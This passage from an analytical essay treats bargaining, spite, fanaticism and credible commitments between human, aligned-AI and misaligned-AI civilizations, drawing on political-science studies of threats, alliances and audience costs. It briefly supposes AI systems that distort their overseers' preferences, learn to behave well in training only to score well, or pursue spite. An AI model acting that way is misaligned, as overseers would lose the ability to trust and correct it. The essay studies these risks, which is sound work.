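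Better tools for making commitments and disclosing secrets could in principle remove the first two causes. But adopting such tools may be risky for any one developer while several are still competing to build powerful AI, and some commitments may take too much computation to make or check. Even perfect tools would not by themselves remove miscoordination, as commitment races show, or a preference for conflict, since a party that enjoys the other's losses may prefer war to any available deal.

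Return to the dispute over 100 units in which war is worth 30 to each side. Suppose each side now subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *s* of whatever the other side gets. Side A prefers a share *x* to war if

*x* − *s*(100 − *x*) ≥ 30 − 30*s*

so the least it will accept is (30 + 70*s*) / (1 + *s*). With no spite, that is 30. If *s* is 0.5 on both sides, each insists on at least 43.3, and the bargaining range shrinks from 40 units to about 13. If *s* is 1, only an even split will do, and above 1 no deal is possible, however well the two sides can commit.

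Goodwill has the opposite effect. If A added a quarter of B's gains to its own payoff, it would accept as little as 16.7. Peace would be easier to reach, but if B knew about A's goodwill, it could demand 83 and expect to get it.

### Alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary

An AI is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its overseers want. Such an AI could ask its overseers before starting a war, so it would start one they would reject on reflection only if two things went wrong. It would have to lack some skill that cooperation requires, or misunderstand how its overseers want it to bargain, and consulting them would have to fail to catch the mistake.

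Developers might lock in a design that cannot solve commitment problems. An AI might unintentionally distort its overseers' preferences, after which their approval would mean little. A catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct the AI. Even a diligent AI could struggle to find out what its overseers want, because it needs to know how bad they think a given war would be and how they would reason about a hard bargaining problem. Most people have probably never formed a view on how to reason about such problems.

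Developers may be able to avoid training spiteful AI systems without aligning them. If developers train two systems to guard vaults and repeatedly keep whichever scores higher, each can win by lowering the other's score, so the process may favor systems that like harming their rivals. Developers could remove this pressure by not making the systems compete, even if they failed to make either one honest. They would have to do so early, before a system learned to behave well in training merely to score well. Human evolution is a rough parallel. An observer might not have predicted what people would come to value, but could have guessed from the competition among them that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

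An AI that faithfully served spiteful people would act on their spite, which a misaligned AI could lack. Intent alignment also does not prevent a war that the AI's overseers want.

### Values that make compromise easier

Kokotajlo recalls a friend who announced during a board game that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo didn't comply. He suspects that most people around the world would have called the threat unsportsmanlike or even bullying, and would have called giving in to it cowardly.

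Unlike the agents in Kokotajlo's race, people with such norms care about how an offer came about. They have some reason to keep a promise after it stops being useful, and some reason to refuse a bully even when refusing leaves them worse off. A paperclip maximizer would have to give itself these dispositions, perhaps by rewriting its goals as Miller and colleagues propose. An aligned AI might have them from the start, depending on what its makers meant by alignment. An AI that shared people's goals for the future, but not their scruples about how to reach them, would bargain much like the paperclip maximizer.

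Diminishing returns to resources could also help a human-aligned civilization bargain. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that a civilization loses little by giving or trading away resources that would bring it little or no gain. Its examples include research, where productivity has declined, and hard computing problems, where extra resources achieve less and less. Both would affect a paperclip maximizer too, but its final goal doesn't have diminishing returns. The last ton of metal makes as many paperclips as the first, while a person's thousandth planet probably adds very little to a good life.

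Suppose that war destroys 40 of the 100 units and the winner takes the other 60, with each side equally likely to win. A party whose satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources values this gamble at 30 units. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, it values the gamble at only 15 units, because 0.5 × √60 = √15. Two parties of the second kind would therefore accept any split between 15 and 85, a much wider range than the 30 to 70 acceptable to two parties of the first kind.

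When only one side has diminishing returns, the wider range comes with a worse deal for that side. Under the Nash bargaining solution, it gets about 40 units and its opponent gets 60, because it has more to fear from the gamble.

Some human values do not have diminishing returns. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) suggests that most people, judging selfishly, would be happy with a galaxy or two, but moral goals tend to require more. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would regard every unused galaxy as a waste. An AI that served impartial moral ideals could therefore seek as many resources as one that made paperclips.

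An AI that always wants more resources may still prefer a settlement to war. Suppose it can have 10 units for certain or fight for all 100, getting nothing if it loses. If its goal grows in proportion to resources, it fights when its chance of winning is above 10 percent. A party whose goal grows with the square root of resources fights only above 32 percent. The two choose differently only when the chance is between 10 and 32 percent, as it might be for a fairly weak AI facing a small offer. A paperclip maximizer would also accept any trade that yielded more paperclips, because it has no pride or grievance to stop it.

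### Values that get in the way of a deal

People have pride and grievances. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It lists five common causes of war: private information, overconfidence, refusal to compromise, leaders who escape the costs of war, and commitment problems. It argues that fanaticism aggravates all but the first.

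The Islamic State (ISIS) had a budget of perhaps $2 billion, but overconfidence led it to fight a coalition backed by the United States, whose military budget was hundreds of billions. Better commitment devices would not have helped, because the group was wrong about its chances of winning.

Refusal to compromise often involves *sacred values*, which people will not trade for anything. The Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the holiest site in Judaism. Religious fundamentalists on both sides have assassinated their own leaders for being willing to compromise over the Holy Land. Offering a rational bargain over something sacred can easily backfire. Powell proposed tossing a coin for things that are hard to divide, but someone who refuses to sell a holy place is unlikely to risk losing it in a coin toss. A civilization that held a particular star sacred would create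 the same difficulty for its neighbors, which they could avoid by leaving the star alone unless they also held it sacred.

Honor can make a war hard to end as well as hard to avoid. Imperial Japan treated surrender as a disgrace. Its government fought on after losing its navy, its air force and its supply lines, and did not surrender until after the second atomic bomb. Japan's threat to keep fighting was therefore highly credible, but Japan gained little from that credibility.

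Commitment problems arise because a fanatic's threats are more credible than a fanatic's promises. Someone the fanatic considers evil has good reason to believe a death threat and little reason to believe an offer of protection. Nazi Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 despite their non-aggression pact. A similar gap between threats and assurances appeared in the models of a powerful unified AI, where it came from hidden copies and unchecked power. Because the fanatic's gap comes from hatred, a fanatical civilization might find it hard to reassure others even if they could inspect everything it owned.

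The desire for revenge may be fairly common. The essay reports its own survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, with an analysis of the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. It counted people who agreed that, if hell did not exist, humanity should create it to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The samples were not representative, many people answered inconsistently, and answers to abstract questions about hell are weak evidence of how anyone would negotiate. Still, a party that thinks its enemy deserves to suffer has something like the spite in the earlier calculation, which shrinks the range of possible deals.

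A paperclip maximizer would have no holy places and no desire to punish anyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics who control an intent-aligned AI rather than from a misaligned one. It argues that reflection probably would not solve the problem, because many fanatics want to become more devout, and an AI that served their idealized selves might pursue the same cause with more zeal.

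This argument applies to only some human values. On the same account, most people compromise and are happy to trade. How a single aligned AI bargained would therefore depend heavily on whose values it had. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that moderate-sounding values can be dangerous too, citing the anti-communist killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia. Between 500,000 and 1 million people died in the killings, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. On this view, an outside civilization should also worry about a confident society that believes its values are universal and benevolent, because such a society might see conquest as a kindness.

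### Threats that exploit compassion

Aversion to cruelty should make a civilization's assurances more believable, since it would dislike breaking them, but the same aversion would make its threats less believable. An outsider might doubt, for example, that a humane civilization would destroy an inhabited world just because it had threatened to.

Compassion also gives enemies more to threaten. The worst outcome for a paperclip maximizer is that no paperclips exist, so an enemy can threaten it only with the loss of its resources and whatever it hoped to gain later. An enemy can threaten a civilization that cares about suffering with something worse than losing everything, because the enemy could create new victims, and the civilization considers a world full of suffering worse than an empty one.

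These threats could take few resources to carry out. Many philosophers think that a good life needs many things, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, while intense pain is very bad on its own. If so, making something terrible may take far fewer resources than making something good. Suppose an enemy can use 1 unit of resources to simulate minds in pain, and the civilization considers this as bad as losing 50 units. The civilization would hand over up to 50 units to prevent it. If the same unit used on weapons would destroy 2 units of a paperclip maximizer's metal, the maximizer would hand over at most 2. The threat to simulate suffering is also more credible because the enemy loses only 1 unit by carrying it out.

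This argument is the best support for Kokotajlo's remark, because it explains how an aligned AI's wars could be worse than an empty universe. It doesn't show that the aligned AI would face more threats. An enemy gains nothing by threatening a civilization known never to give in, and human norms against yielding to bullies might help it build that reputation. But a compassionate civilization would find that policy painful to keep, because after each refusal the enemy might carry out its threat against the victims. The civilization could also adopt a surrogate goal to draw threats away from what it most cares about.

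### Aligned, misaligned and alien civilizations

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have tried to compare the value of human, AI and alien civilizations directly. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, part of a 2025 series on civilizations that spread through space, starts from a principle of mediocrity, which says to assume that humanity's future civilization would produce about as much value as any other unless there is evidence that it is exceptional. The series includes a guess that other civilizations would produce 95 to 99 percent as much value per unit of resources as humanity's.

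It also estimates that other civilizations would eventually claim at least 84 percent of the resources humanity would otherwise have used. That figure relies on a disputed approach to decisions, in which people count the effects of choices made by their exact copies elsewhere in the universe. Multiplying it by a more cautious 90 percent for value per unit of resources gives about 75 percent, so only about a quarter of the value would be lost if humanity never spread into space. A misaligned AI then looks worse than extinction, because it would occupy space that aliens might have used well and, the series assumes, create nothing of value.

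Writers who give special weight to preventing suffering compare the same futures differently. Some of them expect human expansion to do more harm than good. On that view, preventing human extinction still helps if other civilizations would be bad enough, which requires

*x* > 1 / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that others would colonize the same space if humans died out, and *x* is how many times as bad as humanity's their colonization would be. If *p* is 30 percent, *x* must be more than 3.3 to meet the condition. The condition is slightly too lenient, because later arrivals would reach less of the space. A very tentative judgment from this side of the debate is that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would, which is similar to Kokotajlo's remark.

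No data support these figures, because the only known technological civilization has not yet left its solar system. Neither comparison models conflict at contact. One multiplies resources by value per unit, and the other uses harm per unit of space and time that a civilization influences. The writers concerned with suffering point out that rational parties can forgo huge gains from trade, but they don't estimate how often two civilizations would do so or how much damage would follow.

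Conflict could easily change the ranking, because the series' guess leaves a gap of only 1 to 5 percent between humanity and other civilizations. If human values led a civilization into wars that others avoided, and it lost a tenth of its resources in them, it would fall behind. If human values instead kept it out of such wars while others fought them, its lead would be several times larger than the guess implies.

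## The record of states: democracies, autocracies and their pledges

For centuries, states with strong checks on their rulers and states with weak ones have threatened one another, borrowed money and signed treaties. They are the closest historical analogues to the plural civilization and the unified AI, respectively, and researchers can count how often their pledges worked. But states choose which threats to make and which treaties to sign, so the recorded cases are a poor sample of the possible ones.

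### Do democracies make better threats?

Fearon suggested in 1994 that democracies might signal more credibly than autocracies, because elected leaders cannot control whether voters punish them for backing down. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz added another reason. An opposition party that wants to win office will usually attack a threat it expects to fail, so if it supports the government, the target learns that the threat is probably genuine.

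Early tests supported this view. Schultz used the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers confrontations between states since 1816, and checked whether the target of each challenge responded with military action. Targets did so less often when the challenger was a democracy.

*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) found the same pattern after 1945 but argued that it came from treating all autocracies alike. Most dictators depend on other powerful people who could remove them. A dictator's public threat can therefore carry audience costs if those people can coordinate and dislike seeing a leader back down, and if outsiders can see that they might act.

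The Soviet Union met these conditions after Stalin. In 1964 party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev with the help of the secret police, which he did not personally control. Nearly all of those leaders kept their jobs. Argentina's military junta ousted three leaders between 1976 and 1983. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave high offices to relatives, so foreigners had no reason to think anyone could punish him for bluffing.

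Weeks estimated how often a target would resist each kind of government in a dispute over policy, holding factors such as military strength and distance constant. The sample included 1,582 disputes.

| Government making the challenge | Estimated chance of military resistance |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
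| Personalist dictatorship, in which the leader controls appointments and the security forces | 48% |

Some of these estimates are imprecise, but the gap between stable democracies and personalist dictatorships is statistically clear. A standard democracy score did not explain the differences among autocracies. The single-party result also fits poorly with Schultz's explanation, since such regimes usually ban public opposition. If Weeks is right, a plural civilization would not need mass elections to make its threats credible, and a small council that could visibly dismiss its leader might be enough.

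### What the older data measured

These findings all depend on whether military resistance is a good measure of a failed threat. A confrontation enters the disputes dataset when one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, whether or not it demands anything. If a patrol boat seized a foreign trawler and the other government only protested, the dataset could record a challenge that met no resistance, even though neither state had made a demand or conceded one. A target can also reject a demand without responding militarily.

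In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that the datasets used to support the democratic advantage contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. They repeated the test with data Sechser had collected for the purpose.

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) describes how he built this dataset. A state makes a *compellent* threat to get its target to change something, and a *deterrent* threat to keep its target from changing something. Sechser included a case only if one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats made during wars and threats against rebels or terrorists. He also left out demands for something the challenger had already seized, because the target could comply with those by doing nothing.

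These rules sometimes separate cases that look alike. Robert Kennedy's private warning to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis counts, because the Soviets believed he spoke for the president. China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea does not count, because American troops had not yet entered.

On Sechser's main measure, a threat succeeds if the target voluntarily meets the substance of the demand. The American threat against Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, even though the United States and its allies later drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait.

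Of the 210 threats found in the search, 87 (41.4 percent) succeeded. Democracies succeeded in 26 of 65 cases (40.0 percent) and other states in 61 of 145 (42.1 percent). Downes and Sechser likewise concluded that democracies' threats were no more successful than others.

The comparison is imprecise because it includes only 65 democratic threats. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points in favor of the other states to 12 points in favor of democracies. The data count against a large democratic advantage but are consistent with a moderate one. Sechser's comparison also leaves Weeks's distinction among autocracies largely untested, because it does not separate personalist dictatorships from regimes whose elites can remove the leader.

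Military preparations made a much bigger difference than regime type. Threats succeeded half the time (81 of 162) when the challenger mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers, but 12.5 percent of the time (6 of 48) when it did neither. States that mobilize may already be more serious about their threats. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a costly display can make a threat credible, and a unified AI could mobilize as well as any democracy.

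Sunk costs of this kind failed to reassure a rival in Patell and Guest's model, but that is not a drawback when the sender wants to look willing to fight.

### The threats that states choose to make

Sechser found that threats by stronger states succeeded less often. Threats by challengers that outspent their targets on armed forces succeeded 36.2 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for other challengers. Nuclear-armed states won full compliance in only 6 of 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons.

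Sechser has argued elsewhere that targets have more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger because they fear for their reputation. A state that yields once may invite further demands, and a stronger challenger is better able to make them. This problem is close to Pauly's assurance dilemma, and it would be serious for a unified AI that could easily carry out its threats.

Another possible explanation is selection. A weak state may make a demand only when it has good reason to think the other side will yield, while a strong state can risk refusal or demand more. Challengers outspent their targets in more than three-quarters of Sechser's cases, so most of the evidence comes from states that challenged weaker ones.

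The same problem affects the comparison between democracies and autocracies. Suppose a democracy's threats succeed 70 percent of the time in easy disputes and 40 percent in hard ones, while an autocracy's succeed 60 and 30 percent of the time. The democracy is more credible in both kinds of dispute. If the autocracy makes threats only in easy disputes, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the democracy relies on its greater credibility and makes a third of its threats in hard disputes, its success rate is also 60 percent:

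(2/3 × 70) + (1/3 × 40) = 60

The most credible threats may not appear in the data, because a target that sees a demand coming can give way before anyone makes it. Sechser sensibly excluded unspoken demands, since they may fail merely because the target misunderstood them. His success rates therefore describe open confrontations, not coercive power in general.

Selection also bears on whether checks on power keep a state from making threats. Counting each state once per year, democracies made up about 32 percent of states between 1918 and 2001, but 36 percent of challengers when Sechser counted each member of a threatening coalition separately. By these figures, democracies were not especially reluctant to threaten others.

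Democracies may be more restrained with one another. Poznansky and Scroggs (2016), in *Ballots and Blackmail*, found that two democracies were significantly less likely to engage in coercive diplomacy than other pairs of states, and that the result held under several statistical methods. The difference is slight in the raw counts. Of the 242 challenger-target pairs in Sechser's data, 20 (8.3 percent) consisted of two democracies, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected if states had paired off at random. The finding therefore depends on comparing pairs that had similar opportunities to threaten each other.

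It also gives an autocratic neighbor little reassurance, since democracies directed 54 of their 88 challenges at autocracies. By analogy, two plural civilizations might rarely threaten each other, but either might still threaten a unified AI.

### Promises to creditors

Government borrowing offers a way to study how credible a state's promises are. No ordinary court can force a ruler to repay, so the interest rate partly measures how much the lender believes the ruler's promise.

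The best-known historical study, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), examined England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Parliament gained firmer control over public finance, which made it harder for the Crown to break its contracts on its own. North and Weingast argued that the new institutions let the government commit credibly to upholding property rights.

The essay *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* gives their main figures. The government owed £1 million in 1688, £16.7 million ten years later and £78 million by 1750. The interest rate on government debt fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1739. Greater government demand for loans would normally have raised the rate by itself, so the fall suggests that lenders had become more willing to lend.

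If trust caused the fall, it must have changed a great deal. Suppose a completely safe loan pays 3 percent, and a lender loses everything if the government defaults. At 14 percent, the lender breaks even with a yearly default risk of about 9.6 percent, because 0.904 × 1.14 is roughly 1.03. A lender who accepts 3 percent must regard the government as completely safe.

The timing, however, is a problem for this interpretation. The 14 percent rate dates from five years after the Revolution, when the new institutions should already have been reassuring lenders. In a later paper with the same main title, *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh report that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the following decades. Wars and political instability continued to move interest rates for much of the eighteenth century. Other critics attribute the eventual fall in rates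 to different causes, such as lobbying by creditors.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of the Revolution but points to different constitutional reforms from those North and Weingast emphasized. Critics had objected that the reforms North and Weingast chose came gradually and began before 1688. Cox replies that a reform can have precedents and still be revolutionary in its effects.

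The dispute weakens the most famous example of the general idea but does not refute the idea itself. Checks on a ruler may make promises more believable, though perhaps only after lenders have watched those checks work for decades. Two civilizations meeting for the first time would have no such record to study, unless each could show the other its history in a form that was hard to fake.

English lenders had a further advantage over an outside civilization. The winners of the Revolution wanted to protect their own wealth, so the people who could now block the Crown shared interests with its creditors. An outside civilization would have no seats in a plural civilization's legislature, so its safety would depend on finding groups there that wanted to keep the peace for their own reasons.

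### Allies and new leaders

Alliances are a more direct test of promises to foreigners. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) found that allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time when war tested their obligations. An earlier estimate was much lower, about 27 percent, partly because it counted whether allies fought alongside each other, regardless of whether their treaties required them to.

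Even the higher figure may understate how reliable alliances are. An aggressor has more reason to attack a country if it expects that country's allies to stay out, so wars tend to test the weakest alliances. A firm alliance may prevent the attack, and then it isn't counted.

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states were more likely to break alliances if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. Democracies were less likely than other states to break them. The first result fits the models in which a power shift or a type shift undermines an old promise.

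Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied what happens to alliances when a new leader depends on different social groups from the previous one. Such changes made autocracies more likely to violate their alliances but had little effect in democracies. A plural civilization with frequent elections can therefore still be reliable if its institutions keep new leaders from abandoning old commitments.

The Iran nuclear deal shows that those institutions can let a president make a pledge that most of Congress opposes. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds vote. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it, but opponents in the Senate did not have the 60 votes needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote.

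President Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. No one in the United States had the power to stop him. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

The United States has many veto players, but none of them had a veto over withdrawal. Senate approval might not have changed this, since President George W. Bush took the country out of the Senate-approved Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking Congress. An outsider who wants a lasting promise from a plural civilization should therefore check who can cancel it, because the number of people who approved it may not matter.

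Audience costs did not protect the Iran deal either. Trump had campaigned against it, so leaving was consistent with his public position. Voters who would punish a leader for breaking his own promise may reward a successor who promised to end it.

One case cannot show how often this happens. But it matters for the comparison with autocracies, because a democracy that lets one person cancel its agreements may be less reliable than the average democracy in the alliance studies.

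### Why a dictator is not a unified AI

Dictators resemble a unified AI mainly in that few people can overrule them, but they differ from it in ways that affect almost every finding about their pledges.

If a dictator has a 5 percent chance each year of losing power through death or a coup, the chance that the same person still rules after 30 years is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 percent. A foreign government that trusts the dictator must therefore also guess what the successor will want. A unified AI with a stable goal might avoid this problem if its copies and successors kept the same goal.

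Weeks found little support for the argument that targets might resist personalist leaders because they expect a weak attack, rather than because they think the leader is bluffing. According to this argument, these leaders weaken their own armies to make coups harder, or keep troops at home to control the population. Even if the argument were right, a unified AI that controlled its own machines would have no generals to fear, so it would not need to weaken its forces to prevent a coup.

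The formal case for a unified AI's credibility depends on outsiders being able to read and verify its source code. No human ruler has been transparent in that way, so the record of dictatorships cannot count against it. That record is more relevant to a unified AI whose code outsiders could not read or verify. Such an AI would lack both the transparency that the formal models assume and the domestic rivals who, on Weeks's account, make some dictators' threats believable.

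Most democracies are also imperfect stand-ins for the plural civilization, because one president or prime minister often makes the threats, commands the armed forces and can act before anyone objects. The European Union is a closer match in some respects, because its member governments have different interests and can block many of its decisions.

### Bargaining with parliaments behind you

Schelling's conjecture holds that a negotiator can gain from having limited freedom to make concessions. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, tested it on the talks that produced the EU's Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. All 15 member governments had to agree to the treaty, and each then had to win approval for it in parliament or a referendum.

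For each country, König and Slapin identified the party whose votes would decide ratification and estimated its views from polls of its supporters, on a scale from 0 (against European integration) to 1 (fully in favor). A score below 0.5 in any area counted as a domestic constraint. The 15 states had 33 constraints on substantive matters such as agriculture and workers' rights, but only 5 on the EU's institutions and procedures.

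They then treated constraints as a source of patience. If the side that makes the first offer has patience δ<sub>1</sub> and the other has δ<sub>2</sub>, the first side's share out of 100 is

100(1 − δ<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>)

Finland had constraints in five of the six substantive areas, so its patience was 5/6. The European Parliament, which had no domestic parliament to satisfy, got a patience of 0. If the European Parliament made the first offer, the formula gave it 16.7 and Finland 83.3.

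This assumes rather than proves that a constrained negotiator is patient and therefore powerful, so the test was how close the predictions came to the treaty. On a map of the governments' positions, the match between Finland and the European Parliament missed the outcome on substantive issues by 0.70. Models in which an agenda-setter made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with no explicit role for domestic constraints, missed by 1.24 or 1.43.

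The advantage disappeared on institutional issues, where the best prediction with constraints missed by 1.09, slightly more than the models without constraints, which missed by 1.01 and 1.03. The study therefore supports Schelling less on institutional issues than on the other set.

Denmark came closest to getting what it wanted on both. Its parliament was fairly skeptical of integration, and the treaty needed either a five-sixths majority there or a referendum. Danish voters had rejected the previous EU treaty in 1992, so other governments had reason to fear another rejection. However, a government whose position happens to lie near the final compromise will look powerful even if it had no influence.

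Division at home did not always help a government. König and Slapin expected a skeptical parliament to help only if the government itself was less keen on integration than its partners. Austria and Denmark fit this description on substantive issues, and the outcome was close to what both wanted. France, Italy and the Netherlands had skeptical parliaments on some issues but governments that strongly favored integration, and the outcome was farther from what they wanted. Sweden was in a similar situation but came close to getting what it wanted. This evidence covers only six governments in one negotiation.

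### The price of a better deal

Trade talks between the EU and the United States are a test with more at stake for both sides. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) argue in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* that the EU often did well because its negotiators had to satisfy so many governments.

Some of the evidence comes from 75 cases between 1975 and 1993 in which the United States used Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. Twenty of the cases targeted the EU. An earlier analysis by Duchesne found that American negotiators achieved less against targets with more domestic constraints.

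The EU was also a much stronger opponent than the other main targets. Clark and colleagues compared how badly an interruption of trade would hurt each side, allowing for the size of its economy. A ratio of 1 means the two sides were equally exposed. The ratio was 1.03 for the EU, 0.25 for Japan and 0.08 for Canada, so Japan and Canada had much more to lose than the United States. The EU was the only major target that was both highly constrained and about as strong as the United States, so it is hard to tell which feature won the concessions.

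The negotiations over farm subsidies illustrate this mechanism. In 1987 the United States proposed ending all farm subsidies by 2000. France and some other members of the European Community wanted to keep export subsidies, and the members could all agree only on a position the United States would not accept. Attempts to conclude the talks failed in December 1990 and again a year later.

The members then reformed their farm policy and gave their negotiators more freedom. In November 1992 the two sides reached the Blair House agreement, which would have cut the volume of subsidized exports by 21 percent and spending on them by 36 percent over six years.

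French farmers protested, and the French government demanded changes. In September 1993 the EU's members agreed to ask for a "clarification" and informally decided to approve the final result by consensus, which restored France's veto. The American negotiators faced a deadline in December, when their special authority from Congress would expire. They reopened the agreement and accepted weaker terms.

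The French veto won the EU a better deal, as Schelling's conjecture predicts, but it did so by undoing an agreement that the EU's own negotiators had made. An outside civilization that had watched this might save its best offer until everyone with a veto had approved the deal, or refuse to negotiate with anyone who could not guarantee ratification. The veto's gains also depended on an opponent that wanted a deal and was running out of time, and neither might be true of a very patient unified AI.

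Vetoes may help a negotiator mainly when it is defending its existing policies. Meunier's *What Single Voice?* compares the farm talks with disputes over government contracts and air travel. When the United States wanted the EU to change its policies, a unanimity rule made the EU a tough bargainer, because the Americans could get no more than the most reluctant member would concede. The EU's internal rules mattered less to the outcome when it was the one seeking change from the United States.

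Hugo Paemen, the EU's chief negotiator in the trade round, saw other disadvantages. Member states revealed their positions while agreeing on a common one, so the Americans could often work out how far the EU would go. The need for agreement also made it hard for the EU to offer anything new or to act quickly in the last hours of a negotiation. If a plural civilization worked the same way, it would be hard to push into giving up territory, but it would struggle to win concessions from others, and its neighbors would know its limits before the talks began.

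## Experiments with people: broken pledges, observers and groups

Governments choose when to threaten and when to promise, which makes their record hard to interpret. In a survey experiment, researchers make that choice instead. They describe an invented crisis to many people, change one detail at random, and compare the answers. The drawback is that respondents have nothing at stake.

Internal checks can make a plural civilization's pledges credible only if its citizens would punish a leader who broke one and outsiders know this. Researchers have tested both conditions, though more often with threats than with promises of restraint.

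### Do citizens punish a leader who breaks a pledge?

Most studies of this question follow a design that the political scientist Michael Tomz published in 2007. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops but never sent them. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

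*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which reports these figures, extended the design to promises of restraint. Its 2,226 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Some read that the president had promised to stay out of the conflict and then sent troops to push the invader back. Others read that the president had changed course after learning something new about the country's interests, and that military experts agreed.

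| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops after new information | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out after new information | 65% |

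A president who failed to carry out a threat lost 22 points, and one who broke a promise lost 12, compared with a president who took the same action without breaking a pledge.

A leader who has already made a pledge must choose between keeping it and breaking it. Keeping a threat earns 24 points more than breaking it, but keeping a promise of restraint earns only 10 points more. If new information provides an excuse, breaking the threat earns 12 points more than carrying it out, and breaking the promise makes no difference. The comparisons involving an excuse are rough, because Levy and colleagues did not test how people would judge a president who ignored the new information. The excuse might also work less well in practice, because a real president's rivals would have good reason to dispute it, and nobody in the invented crisis does.

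Levy and colleagues suggest that people may understand a promise to stay out of a conflict as applying only for now. Abraham Lincoln promised in March 1861 not to invade the South, but by the end of June, after Southern forces had bombarded Fort Sumter, he was planning an attack in Virginia.

Even the smaller penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. People again punished the empty threat, but a president who broke the promise to stay out got as much support as a consistent one.

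A neighbor worried about attack cares most about the promise of restraint. In Patell and Guest's model, such a promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Losing 10 or 12 points of approval, or none, seems unlikely to outweigh the gain from conquering a helpless rival. However, the president in these experiments breaks the promise in order to help a country under invasion. Citizens might be much harsher towards a leader who attacked the people to whom the promise was made.

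### What exactly are they punishing?

The standard comparison is between a president who threatens war and then backs down and one who stays out. The first president has broken a pledge but has also threatened war, so the comparison can overstate the penalty for breaking the pledge. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) designed an experiment to separate the two penalties. They call the penalty for making the threat at all a *belligerence cost*. They conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs varies considerably depending on who the leader's supporters are.

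Only the penalty for inconsistency can bind a leader. Suppose approval falls from 50 to 42 percent when a leader makes a threat, and then to 30 percent when the leader backs down. The first 8 points, like a sunk cost, are lost whatever the leader does next, so only the other 12 give the leader a reason to follow through.

Some of those 12 points may reflect a judgment of the leader's ability. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that the stories in earlier experiments also changed what people expected to happen, so a leader who backed down looked incompetent for failing to get what the public wanted. They find that this explains most of the measured penalty. If so, the penalty would do little to deter treachery, because a leader who broke a promise of peace and won quickly might look competent.

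Another explanation is that citizens want to protect their country's reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a test in which some Americans read about their own president and others about a foreign leader. Americans have no obvious reason to protect another country's reputation, yet they also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. The penalty was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because people thought less of a foreign leader who had stayed out of the crisis from the start than of a president who had done the same. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, found that worry about whether others would believe future American pledges explained much of the disapproval in their study.

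The reason citizens punish broken pledges matters if two civilizations expect to meet only once. A reputation would then be of little use, so citizens who punish only to protect one would have little reason to do so. Citizens who simply dislike leaders who talk and don't act would still have a reason to punish them.

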